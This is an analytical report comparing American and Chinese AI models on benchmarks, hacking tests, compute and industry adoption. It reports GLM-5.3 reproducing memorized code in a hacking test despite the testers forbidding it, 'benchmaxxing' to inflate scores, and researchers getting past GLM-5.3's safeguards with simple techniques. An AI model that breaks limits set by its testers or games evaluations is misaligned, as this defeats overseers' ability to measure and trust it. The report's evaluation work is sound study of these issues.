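Developers collect much of their training text from the web, where a public benchmark's questions, and often the answers, may also appear. A model trained on them can score well by remembering the answers, a problem called contamination.

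GPQA-Diamond is a public set of multiple-choice science questions written by experts with doctorates. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90% on it, against 96% for GPT-5.5. On the held-out PortBench, the scores were 44% and 78%. Contamination may not explain all of the difference between the 6-point and 34-point gaps. A model that scores 90% can trail by at most ten points, and PortBench involves rewriting programs, which is a much longer task than answering a multiple-choice question.

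PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified, a public set of real software faults to fix, at least test the same field. DeepSeek scored 30 points lower on the held-out PortBench than on the public test, while GPT-5.5 scored 3 points lower. The drop was 32 points for GPT-5.4 mini, a small American model, and 19 for Opus 4.6. PortBench therefore seems to separate strong models from weaker ones in both countries. The table doesn't show that DeepSeek trained on the answers, but it does show that the public tests made the gap look smaller than it was.

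CAISI found much the same with Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. Z.ai placed the model between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, but in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) it scored 42% on PortBench, while the older Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. Moonshot's older Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, had similarly uneven results. It scored 93% on one mathematics test, against 92% for GPT-5, but solved only 40% of the tasks in a cyber benchmark, against 74% for GPT-5.

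The evidence of memorization is more direct for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking ability, planted faults in open-source programs and had the model look for them. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that code the model reconstructed from memory contributed to roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. Sometimes the remembered code gave an early clue, and sometimes it only supported a finding the model had already made. In separate tests, the model repeatedly reproduced memorized code even though Irregular had forbidden it. Cutting off the model's internet access does not prevent this, because the memorized code is stored in its weights.

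Irregular had seen closed models use memorized code too. Contamination therefore raises scores in both countries, and nobody has measured where it raises them more. Suspicion falls mainly on Chinese developers. In *Import AI 465*, Clark thought Kimi K3's brittleness suggested "benchmaxxing", or tuning a model to the popular benchmarks at the expense of other abilities. Clark offers this as an impression, and is a co-founder of Anthropic, which competes with Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot.

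### How the testers ran the models, and at what cost

CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and the most reasoning the model allows. To check for mistakes in its setup, it reproduced DeepSeek's published score on GPQA-Diamond. It capped how much each model could read and write on the longer tasks, and used the same simple agent program for every model. CAISI says its SWE-Bench scores tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of choices like these.

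Small choices in how a test is run can change a model's score by more than the gap being measured. CAISI used a prompt supplied by Z.ai for the mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and the scores were 5–10% lower without it. DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by at most three points on the same three tests. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), Britain's counterpart to CAISI, ran Chinese models without tuning its setup to them. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that this probably understates the best the models can do, though only slightly.

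To test the abilities of closed American models, CAISI used versions without their outer safety filters, so that refusals would not lower the scores. Ordinary customers get the filtered versions. The results therefore compare what the models can do, and a criminal choosing between a filtered American model and an unfiltered Chinese one might rank them differently.

Cost comparisons depend heavily on which model is chosen as the baseline. CAISI excluded American models that performed much worse than DeepSeek V4 Pro or charged much more per token, which left only GPT-5.4 mini. It compared the cost of tasks that both models solved. DeepSeek was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with results ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. List prices alone would not have shown which model was cheaper to use, because DeepSeek charged more than OpenAI for new input ($1.74 per million tokens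 against $0.75), but less for output ($3.48 against $4.50) and a fifth of OpenAI's price for recently processed input. CAISI left out PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for technical reasons, so the comparison covers neither of the held-out tests.

UK AISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with Claude Opus 4.5, a much more expensive model, and found a far larger cost difference than CAISI did. On cyber tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek cost $0.28 per task and Claude cost $12.50, about 45 times as much. DeepSeek was cheaper in both comparisons, but a buyer choosing between it and GPT-5.4 mini should expect savings closer to those CAISI found.

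### Whether a US agency can be the referee

CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce and has a stake in the result. When it published its first evaluation of DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes him and describes CAISI as a key part of efforts to advance American leadership in AI. Outsiders, including those in China, also cannot check CAISI's work by repeating PortBench, because CAISI keeps the questions secret to prevent contamination.

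CAISI responds that it committed to the whole set of benchmarks in advance, so it could not pick the ones on which DeepSeek happened to do badly. This is a good defense against the charge of cherry-picking results, but a weaker one against the charge of choosing favorable fields, because CAISI already knew from its September 2025 evaluation that Chinese models lagged most in software engineering and cyber.

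Other evidence makes the eight-month estimate more believable. DeepSeek's V4 Pro trailed GPT-5.5 by 33 points on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which CAISI did not write. On UK AISI's set of 70 short cyber tasks, V4 Pro performed like a model released five months earlier, and on a long simulated attack it did worse than one released seven months earlier. Epoch AI, which has no government role, used public scores to find a lag of about eight months at the end of 2025. CAISI has also published findings unfavorable to American companies. In 2025 it found that an American model cost 35% less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but in 2026 it found that DeepSeek's model cost less. Eight months was a fair estimate for V4 Pro, probably toward the high end.

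CAISI's choices about what to publish are harder to defend. In a congressional letter to the Commerce Department, Khanna (2026) complained that CAISI had stopped releasing its results on how Chinese models manipulate what they tell users. The center is now called CAISSI, and its evaluations listed by NIST do not include one of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the strongest Chinese model in the December comparisons. Its last published estimate across all fields was a six-month lag for GLM-5.2, and its later reports on Chinese models cover only cyber.

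### The gap in hacking ability

Governments test hacking more than any other ability because a model that can break into computer systems is dangerous no matter who uses it. Hacking is also where the gap between the two countries looked widest in the summer of 2026.

In July, the British and American institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a week after Moonshot launched it. One of their tests, ExploitBench, gives a model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and scores how far the model gets toward a working attack on each. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) gives Kimi K3 32%. Shen's *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026) reports an average of 76% for the leading American models, which the institutes did not name. Kimi never reached the most serious level of attack, while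 the American models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

The second test was a simulated company network with about 20 machines. Completing it takes 32 steps, or about 20 hours of work for a human expert. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17 and the best American models reached step 28.5. Kimi completed all 32 steps in one of its ten attempts, compared with six or seven out of ten for the strongest models.

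The 76% figure probably overstates how far Kimi K3 was behind the American models most people could buy. Earlier the same month, CAISI had published ExploitBench scores of 41% for GPT-5.5 and 38% for Claude Opus 4.8 with the filters off, not far above Kimi's 32%. The two sets of results are not perfectly comparable, since GLM-5.2 scored 21% in one and 24% in the other. The institutes also called their assessment preliminary. They could run only some of their tests because of how Kimi was hosted, and Kimi's overall cyber score came from ExploitBench alone.

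Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August. *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) gives the developer's figures: 54% on ExploitBench, more than twice its predecessor's score, and a narrow win over Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on another cyber benchmark (84.5% against 83.8%). Outside tests support the improvement more strongly than the win. Japan's AI safety institute also found that the model's ability to develop attack code had more than doubled (日本時事新聞, *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価*, 2026). GLM-5.3 completed three of Irregular's 13 realistic attack scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. Neither tester competes with Z.ai. Researchers at Anthropic, which does, agreed that the model was strong but objected to its weak safeguards, which they got around in 64% to 100% of attempts using simple techniques (Fasano, Fleischer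 and colleagues, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

The newest results are in UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (8 December 2026), which reported tests on three new simulated networks with better defenses than the old one. Martin's *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (2026) gives the figures.

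| Simulated network | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Small company network | Completed 3 of 10 attempts | Completed 2 of 10 attempts |
| Harder version of the same network | Completed once | Came close, never completed |
| Hardest network | Never completed | Never completed |

There were too few attempts to show which model is better. A model that succeeds three times out of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But Kimi K3.1 Pro clearly performs at a similar level to Mythos 5, an American model from June, whereas Kimi K3 was not close to the leading American models in July. Each of Kimi K3.1 Pro's successes cost about $42 to run, and it refused none of the tasks.

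Measured in months, the gap has changed much less. Mythos 5 came out between four and five months before Kimi K3.1 Pro. UK AISI estimated that open-weight models lagged in cyber by 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and by 4 to 7 months in July 2026. It now says that the gap "has broadly held". American frontier models have improved in the meantime. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra have both completed the hardest network, although a setup error gave them some extra access at the start.

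Moonshot reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra 65.7% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests ordinary command-line work. So a model can lead at that work and still be months behind at hacking.

Nobody was defending these simulated networks, and UK AISI warns that success on them does not show that a model could break into a well-defended one. The results are better evidence of how the models rank than of the danger to any real company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre expects open-weight models to match today's best closed models in 2027.

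### Distillation

Distillation might explain why Kimi K3 did so much better on general tests than on cyber ones. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and tasks, then trains its own model to produce similar answers. This is much cheaper than discovering good answers by trial and error. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller versions, but the dispute is about distilling a competitor's model without permission.

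A distilled model can copy only the answers its developer collected. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* points out that Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced hacking, so a collection of Claude's answers would contain few examples of it. A model trained on those answers could match Claude at writing ordinary software but remain well behind it at hacking. The British and American institutes tested the American models with the filters off, so they would then have been measuring an ability that no outside customer could have copied.

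The Decoder takes the test results as support for this account, but they would look the same if Moonshot had spent less effort on cyber. The account also doesn't explain why Chinese models were far behind on PortBench, since no safety filter stops a model from rewriting a program in another language. If blocked answers did hold Kimi K3 back, Moonshot overcame the problem quickly, because three months later it released a model that matched Mythos 5 at hacking. Moonshot attributes the newer model's improvements to much more reinforcement learning, which doesn't require answers from a competitor's model.

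OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of DeepSeek distilling its models. In documents published with its 2025 *Nature* paper on R1, DeepSeek said that R1 had not learned by copying the reasoning of OpenAI's models, but accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model could have included text generated by those models. In February 2026, Anthropic accused the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, has since made a similar accusation against Moonshot over Kimi K3.

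Even if the accusations are true, the number of exchanges is a poor measure of how many points or months the Chinese companies gained. A distilled model's abilities are real, unlike a score that comes from memorized answers, and they are equally useful to a customer wherever they came from. Distillation matters more for predicting the gap, because a company that depends on a competitor's answers will find it hard to overtake that competitor and may fall further behind if it loses access. *实测Kimi K3.1* (2026), by the Chinese technology outlet 硅星人, reported that the benefits of distillation had changed while Moonshot was training Kimi K3.1. The British results show no sign that Moonshot fell further behind as a result, at least in cyber.

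### Models that outsiders cannot test

The lags in months so far mostly compare released models. A laboratory always has a model for some time before its customers do, and the two countries' laboratories may not wait equally long. This gives a simple relation:

lag between laboratories = lag between released models + American delay before release − Chinese delay before release

If Chinese models are released three months after comparable American ones, and American companies wait four months to release a finished model while Chinese companies wait one, the Chinese laboratories are six months behind. If the delays are reversed, the laboratories are level. If the delays are equal, the gap between the laboratories is the same three months as the gap between releases.

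On the American side, for example, selected organizations had Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview two months before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same ability, to the public. The lag of a Chinese model that catches up with Fable 5 is therefore two months longer when counted from Mythos Preview than from Fable 5's release, and longer still when counted from the day Anthropic finished training Mythos Preview.

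Leaving out Mythos Preview would make the American lead in hacking look much smaller than it was, but would hardly affect the lead in rewriting software. CAISI had access to the model and included it in the same table as the others. Mythos Preview scored 57% on ExploitBench, compared with 41% for GPT-5.5, and 80% on PortBench, compared with 78% for GPT-5.5.

Governments can also influence whether a model counts as released. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from using Mythos, according to Martin. The strongest American models have since surpassed any on sale. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography now in use.

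Almost all the evidence about unreleased models is about American ones, so adding it to the comparison nearly always makes China's lag look longer. This is because American companies give government testers access to models that the public cannot use, and no Chinese company is known to do the same for CAISI. CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models' abilities cover only open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai, so they would miss a stronger closed model from Alibaba or ByteDance. Nobody outside DeepSeek has published a score for its coming V4.1-Pro.

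The lag between the laboratories is probably longer than the lag between their released models. American companies have held back models because they could be misused, whereas a company trying to catch up has good reason to release its best work quickly. Two extra months is a plausible guess, but it is based on only one American model, Mythos Preview, and the delay before Chinese companies release their models is unknown.

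## Comparing the computing power behind the models

Outsiders can't test unreleased models, so analysts estimate how much compute (computing capacity) laboratories have for building their next ones and use these estimates to forecast whether the gap between the two countries will grow. The United States probably has seven to nine times as much AI compute as China. The best public Chinese models are probably only three to five months behind, although on simple assumptions that difference in compute should put them more than a year behind.

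### What laboratories do with compute

Researchers find better training methods largely by trial and error. They think of a change, train a model with it and see whether the results improve, so the number of chips limits how many ideas they can test. In *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, Tadepalli (2026) uses a simple formula for this, taken from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

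speed of progress ∝ (research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

By this formula, a laboratory with seven times a rival's compute and equally good staff progresses 7^0.45 ≈ 2.4 times as fast. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) similarly estimates that a leading US laboratory has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart and does research about 1.9 times as fast. The advantage grows as AI models take over more of the research, because compute then supplies labor too. If models did all the research, seven times the compute would mean seven times the speed. The exponents are rough, so these numbers are only a guide.

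Compute also limits the size of a model. Pre-training takes about six arithmetic operations per active weight for each token of text. A model that uses 200 billion weights on each pass and is trained on 80 trillion tokens therefore needs 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (8 × 10^13), or about 10^26 operations.

Companies also need chips to run finished models for customers. Parrack counts the greater American capacity to do this as a second advantage, which would hold even if American research were no faster. With nine times the compute and equally good models, the United States could run about nine times as many AI workers as China. The gap would widen if both countries spent the same amount of compute on research. For example, if the United States had 9 units of compute and China had 1, and each spent 0.5 on research, the United States would have 8.5 units left and China 0.5, a 17-fold difference.

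### Estimating the compute at one site

Companies rarely publish how many chips they run, so analysts estimate this from indirect evidence. Epoch AI did so in November 2026 for a Huawei data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, began with satellite images. The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings, but those in the north have few cooling units, so they probably hold no powerful AI chips, which produce far more heat than ordinary servers. For the remaining four buildings, Epoch used the type, size and number of cooling units to estimate how much heat the units could remove, and so how much power the computers inside could draw.

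The table follows the calculation from there, with details from Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*.

| Step | Estimate | What could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Power that the cooling can support | 286 megawatts (MW) | Huawei may have installed more cooling than it needs |
| Share of racks in use | 76%, leaving about 217 MW | The rate is for the whole Horinger area, not this campus |
| Buildings in operation | Three of four, leaving 170 MW | Turning fans and parked cars don't show how many servers are on |
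| Chips | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 older 910B | Epoch inferred the mix from Huawei's sales, assuming a four-month delay before installation |
| Performance per chip | 0.76 of an Nvidia H100 for the 910C | This is peak speed, not speed on real work |
| Total | 81,000 H100-equivalents | The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 |

Analysts use H100-equivalents to add up the computing power of different chips. The conversion divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by that of the H100, according to ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* It leaves out memory, the connections between chips and the quality of the software. CFR's *China’s AI Chip Deficit* reports that DeepSeek's researchers put the 910C at 60% of an H100. Applying that figure alone would reduce the Horinger estimate to about 64,000.

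Measuring in H100-equivalents can also make a newer chip look worse than an older one. Epoch expects Huawei's next building at Horinger to add 37,000 H100-equivalents from about 76,000 Ascend 950 chips, or 0.49 each. The older 910C counts for 0.76, probably because its figure is based on whole-number arithmetic and the 950's is based on the floating-point arithmetic that AI developers usually prefer.

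The largest AI data center in the world is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with compute equivalent to roughly 1.1 million H100s. Horinger has about 7% as much, though given the uncertainty in the estimate for Horinger alone, the share could be between 3% and 12%. Epoch found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger, and expects Horinger to stay far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028.

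### Seven percent and seven times

Dan Wang, writing in Freedom Frequency in November 2026, says that the United States has roughly seven times as much compute as China, which puts China's total at about 14% of the American total. Epoch's 7% figure compares one Chinese site with one American site that is about 14 times larger. Mistaking that 7% for a national figure would make the national gap look twice as large.

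Comparing the two countries' largest sites gives almost no information about their total compute. If one country had a single site with 14 units of compute and another had 14 sites with one unit each, the first country's largest site would be 14 times as large, but the national totals would be equal. The largest site affects how big a model a company can train in one place, but how much AI the country can use depends on its total compute.

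The national figure is also much less well documented. Epoch published its calculation for Horinger, but Wang gives no source or method for "seven times". Parrack's ratio is nine to one. Neither ratio can be exact, because a national total combines uncertain estimates of the chips made at home, imported legally and smuggled in.

China's share of new production is much smaller than its share of existing compute, because Chinese companies also own many Nvidia chips. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) estimate that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much compute as Nvidia. David Feith of the Hudson Institute cites a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It puts Huawei's 2026 output at the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 Nvidia B300 chips, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. The estimates differ partly because the Institute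 for Progress counts all American production, while Somala and Bye count only Nvidia's.

| United States to China | What the ratio compares | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | A leading laboratory in each country | Parrack |
| 7 to 1 | All AI compute | Freedom Frequency |
| 9 to 1 | All AI compute | Parrack |
| 14 to 1 | Colossus 2 and Horinger | Cottier and Bye |
| 25 to 1 | New output of Nvidia and Huawei | Somala and Bye |
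| 43 to 1 up to 111 to 1 | New output of the United States and Huawei, 2026 | Feith |

### Plenty of electricity, too few chips

China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, according to Wang, compared with about 200 in the United States. It is building 39 nuclear power plants, while the United States is building none. Yew and Wen suggest that this could help China narrow the gap (*In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has*, 2026).

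Horinger's figures show that China is far from running out of power. The site draws about 2.1 kilowatts per H100-equivalent, so 20 gigawatts, or 1% of the capacity China has added, could run computers equivalent to more than nine million H100s. Cooling needs extra power, and wind and solar farms produce much less than their rated capacity on average, but the margin is large. All the Ascend 910C chips that Huawei had sold by the end of March 2026, about 907,000 by Epoch's estimate, are equivalent to only about 690,000 H100s.

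Cheap, plentiful electricity lets Huawei compensate for weaker chips by using more of them. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* describes a system that links 384 Ascend 910C chips. Each chip has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell chip, but the system has five times as many chips as Nvidia's equivalent and almost twice the total computing speed. This works only if Huawei has enough chips. In September 2026 it shelved plans to sell its AI chips abroad because demand in China exceeded supply, as Shilov (2026) reported in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*.

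The shortage is mainly of memory. An AI chip combines a processor with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that feed the processor data fast enough to keep it busy. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimated in 2025 that SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, could make tens of millions of processors a year if it used all its advanced production lines for Huawei's Ascend chips, but those processors are of little use without HBM. Epoch AI expects that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM as Huawei and get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. Huawei would then produce about 1% as much computing power as Nvidia. Smuggling in ten times its domestic supply of HBM would raise that to only about 11%.

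If these forecasts are right, the compute gap will widen, as Wang also expects. Electricity is the main thing that could slow the American side, since Wang doubts that the United States can match China in making sure data centers never lack power.

Huawei's software has improved faster than its production. An older Epoch analysis, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, called the software for Chinese chips bug-prone and poorly documented, and expected Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training. By October 2026, Shan and Patel considered Huawei's software mature (*The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, 2026). They expect DeepSeek, which "cannot buy the compute it needs", to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028.

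DeepSeek already serves a substantial share of V4.1 Flash's users on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). In a two-hour sample, the typical answer began after 0.28 seconds and continued at about 138 tokens per second. The requests were long, averaging 98,000 tokens, but DeepSeek had already processed and stored most of that text, which makes a quick start much easier. This is routine use on the evidence ladder, though the figures are DeepSeek's own and cover running a model, not training one.

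Training is harder, because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks. Meituan says it trained a model with a trillion weights on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* lists this among the claims that need to be checked for technical plausibility.

### Export rules, smuggling and rented chips

Around the start of 2026, the United States loosened its chip export restrictions to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which has the same peak speed as the H100 and more memory. The newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200 and B300, remained off limits. In February, Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that the H200 would help Chinese companies train frontier models in the short term. The rules change often, so these details may be out of date, but in November Wang still described American controls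 as a severe constraint.

The effect depends on how many chips China buys. CFR calculated that three million H200s delivered in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029. That would equal about 37 sites like Horinger. But Beijing also restricts purchases of Nvidia chips because it wants Chinese laboratories to buy domestic ones. Washington's permission for sales is therefore poor evidence of how many chips have arrived.

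Wang says that Chinese laboratories also smuggle chips, but there is no reliable public count. Even when chips aren't smuggled, it is hard to establish who uses them. ChinaTalk argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute unless it makes cloud companies identify their customers.

Renting chips abroad is easier to document because it was legal as of May 2026 (Carnegie Endowment, 2026). A Chinese company may not import a B200, but it can pay to use one in another country. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s. At Epoch's rate of 2.5 H100s per B200, that equals about 37,500 H100s, nearly half as much as Horinger. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

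ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts China's access to foreign cloud computing at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026 and 2.8 million by the end of 2027. If the first figure is right, Chinese companies rent more computing power abroad than all the Ascend 910Cs sold by March 2026 could provide.

The ratio of American to Chinese compute depends heavily on whether rented chips count as Chinese. Suppose the United States has seven units of compute and China has one, and Chinese companies rent half a unit from data centers in the American total. If the rented chips count as Chinese, the ratio falls from 7:1 to 6.5:1.5, or about 4:1. Chinese developers also benefit from chips they neither own nor rent, because data centers around the world use American chips to run Chinese models for their own customers, as Bresnick (2026)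 pointed out in *Data centers full of U.S. chips are serving Chinese AI models*.

### From a compute gap to a lag in months

Better algorithms can substitute for chips. If a new method gets the same result with half the operations, a laboratory can train an equally good model with half the compute. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, a laboratory with a seventh of the leader's compute must wait for a sevenfold improvement before it can train a model as good as the leader's present one:

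lag in months = 12 × ln(7) / ln(6) ≈ 13

The result depends on both numbers, and neither is well known.

| Compute ratio | Efficiency triples each year | Rises sixfold | Rises tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 to 1 | 14 months | 8 months | 7 months |
| 7 to 1 | 21 months | 13 months | 10 months |
| 9 to 1 | 24 months | 15 months | 11 months |

Even the shortest of these estimates is longer than the three to five months that separate the best public models. One reason is that the competition is between individual laboratories rather than whole countries. Parrack estimates a compute ratio of 3.5 to 1 between leading laboratories, which at the sixfold rate gives a lag of about eight months instead of 13. The formula also assumes that the follower never gets any more chips. If each year its compute doubled and its algorithms became six times as efficient, it would make up a sevenfold shortage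 in a little over nine months.

This calculation of the lag assumes that both sides have equally good algorithms, so published research doesn't shorten the result, but it helps explain why the assumption is reasonable. Kyle Chan testified to a congressional committee that Chinese laboratories reduce their need for compute and copy each other's published methods. For example, DeepSeek developed a form of attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the earlier ones, that needs less compute, and Z.ai adopted it. Without this sharing, each company would have to repeat the others' experiments, and the lag would probably be longer.

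Open weights and distillation can shorten the lag more directly. A company that starts from another developer's published weights doesn't have to pay for pre-training, and distillation also makes training cheaper. Nobody has measured how many months either method saves.

Some algorithms work less well for a laboratory with less compute, which would lengthen its lag. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a design that makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10^20 operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10^25. If the benefit grew steadily between those sizes, the design would make a run with a seventh of the larger amount about 3.2 times as efficient, instead of four. That difference is too small to change the overall comparison between the leader and the follower.

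### How much compute a frontier model needs

In December 2026, Anthropic gave the strongest reason to doubt forecasts based on compute. Kaplan (2026) wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms account for most of the recent growth in what models can do. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Outsiders had usually guessed higher. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish added that compute tracks frontier progress less closely than people expect, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

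A single large Chinese data center has enough computing power to perform that many operations within weeks. Horinger's chips have a combined peak speed of 1.6 × 10^20 8-bit operations per second. At a third of that speed, they would complete 10^26 operations in about 22 days. Training with 16-bit numbers, which take roughly twice as long to process, would take about six weeks. Huawei would have to devote all three working buildings to the job and keep the chips working together.

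This fits the argument in CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* that China needs a critical mass of compute, not parity with the United States. The paper also warned that a single frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030 if the trend at the time continued, though Kaplan's figures make that less certain.

The 10^26 operations cover training the released model, including its post-training, but not the experiments that taught Anthropic how to train it so efficiently. Those experiments need compute too, so this efficiency doesn't show that compute has stopped mattering. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. A Chinese laboratory may therefore have enough chips for the final training run but too few to discover the best method or to serve as many customers afterward.

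The figures also come from one company and cover only "most" of its models. The commentator Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a reply to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) that Anthropic's largest models may have used more computing power. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though Anthropic can't see their data. If so, another laboratory could use the same 10^26 operations and get a worse model.

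The compute each laboratory can spend on research is probably more useful for forecasting the gap than a national total. Anthropic has begun to publish how it divides its compute, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. A forecaster would need the same figures from DeepSeek or Moonshot to make the comparison.

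## Measuring how widely industry uses AI

Analysts estimate how widely industry uses AI from four kinds of figures: surveys of firms, counts of companies that develop AI, counts of machines such as industrial robots, and records of how much people use particular models. By these measures, Chinese AI companies focus more on factories, vehicles and power grids, and American ones more on software and health care. The United States has a good official survey of firms, but China seems to have published nothing comparable, so the figures don't establish which country has the larger share of firms using AI.

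| Measure | What it counts | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Survey of firms | Firms that say they use AI | How much they use it, and whether it helps |
| Count of AI developers | Companies that build AI for an industry | The firms that buy it, or decide not to |
| Count of machines | Robots installed | Whether the robots use AI, and all AI that isn't in a robot |
| Usage records | Text that particular models process | Models that firms run privately, and what the work was for |

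### How the question changes the rate

An adoption rate is the share of a particular group of firms or people who say they use AI, under a particular definition of use. The main American rate comes from the Census Bureau, which surveys a nationally representative sample of businesses every two weeks. The bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17% and 20% of firms used AI from mid-December 2025 to early May 2026. The newest figure, just over 21% for the second quarter of 2026, comes from TechInformed, which cites a working paper from the US Bureau of Economic Analysis.

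The US Census Bureau counts a firm as using AI if it used AI in any business function during the previous two weeks. Before November 2025, the Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services", which left out simple tasks such as drafting emails. Under that older wording, about 9% of firms were using AI in mid-2025, according to the Federal Reserve (2026). *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports a rate of about 18% by the end of the year, after the wording changed.

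AI use among American firms grew less than the reported rise from 9% in June to 18% in December, because the wording of the survey question changed in between. Allen found that the rate had grown by 68% in the year to September, before the change. At that pace, it would have reached about 12% by December. The new wording probably accounts for most of the other six points.

The four invented firms below show how much the wording matters. The foundry last used AI two months ago.

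| Firm | Employees | Used AI in the past year | Used AI in any business function in the last two weeks | Used AI to produce goods or services in the last two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car plant that inspects parts with AI cameras on every shift | 800 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Bakery whose owner drafts emails with a chatbot every day | 10 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Foundry that designs a mold with AI once a quarter | 90 | Yes | No | No |
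| Trucking company without AI | 100 | No | No | No |
| **Share of firms** | | 75% | 50% | 25% |
| **Share weighted by employees** | | 90% | 81% | 80% |

The last row counts each firm in proportion to its workforce, so the car plant largely determines the result. Real US data show a smaller version of this effect. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, found that 18% of firms used AI around the end of 2025, but that these firms employed 32% of workers, because large firms use AI more. Your AI Reference (2026) gives the Census rates as 37% for firms with at least 250 employees and under 20% for those with four or fewer. An accurate survey of only large companies could therefore report nearly twice the national rate.

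The 32% is the share of workers employed at firms that reported using AI, so it counts a firm's whole workforce even if only one manager uses a chatbot. When asked directly in November 2025, about 41% of individuals said they used generative AI for work, according to Allen. That is more than 32%, so some people were probably using AI at firms that said they didn't use it. The two surveys may also cover different lengths of time.

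American rates of AI use are low for industry in the narrower sense. The information sector led at 39.7%, with finance at 33.9%. Manufacturing was in the lower half of sectors, and transport and construction also lagged, according to the NC Department of Commerce's *How North Carolina Businesses Are Using Artificial Intelligence*. A factory's reported use of AI is also weak evidence of results. The Bureau of Economic Analysis found that the reasons early adopters gave for using AI did not consistently match what later happened in their industries.

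### The nearest Chinese figure

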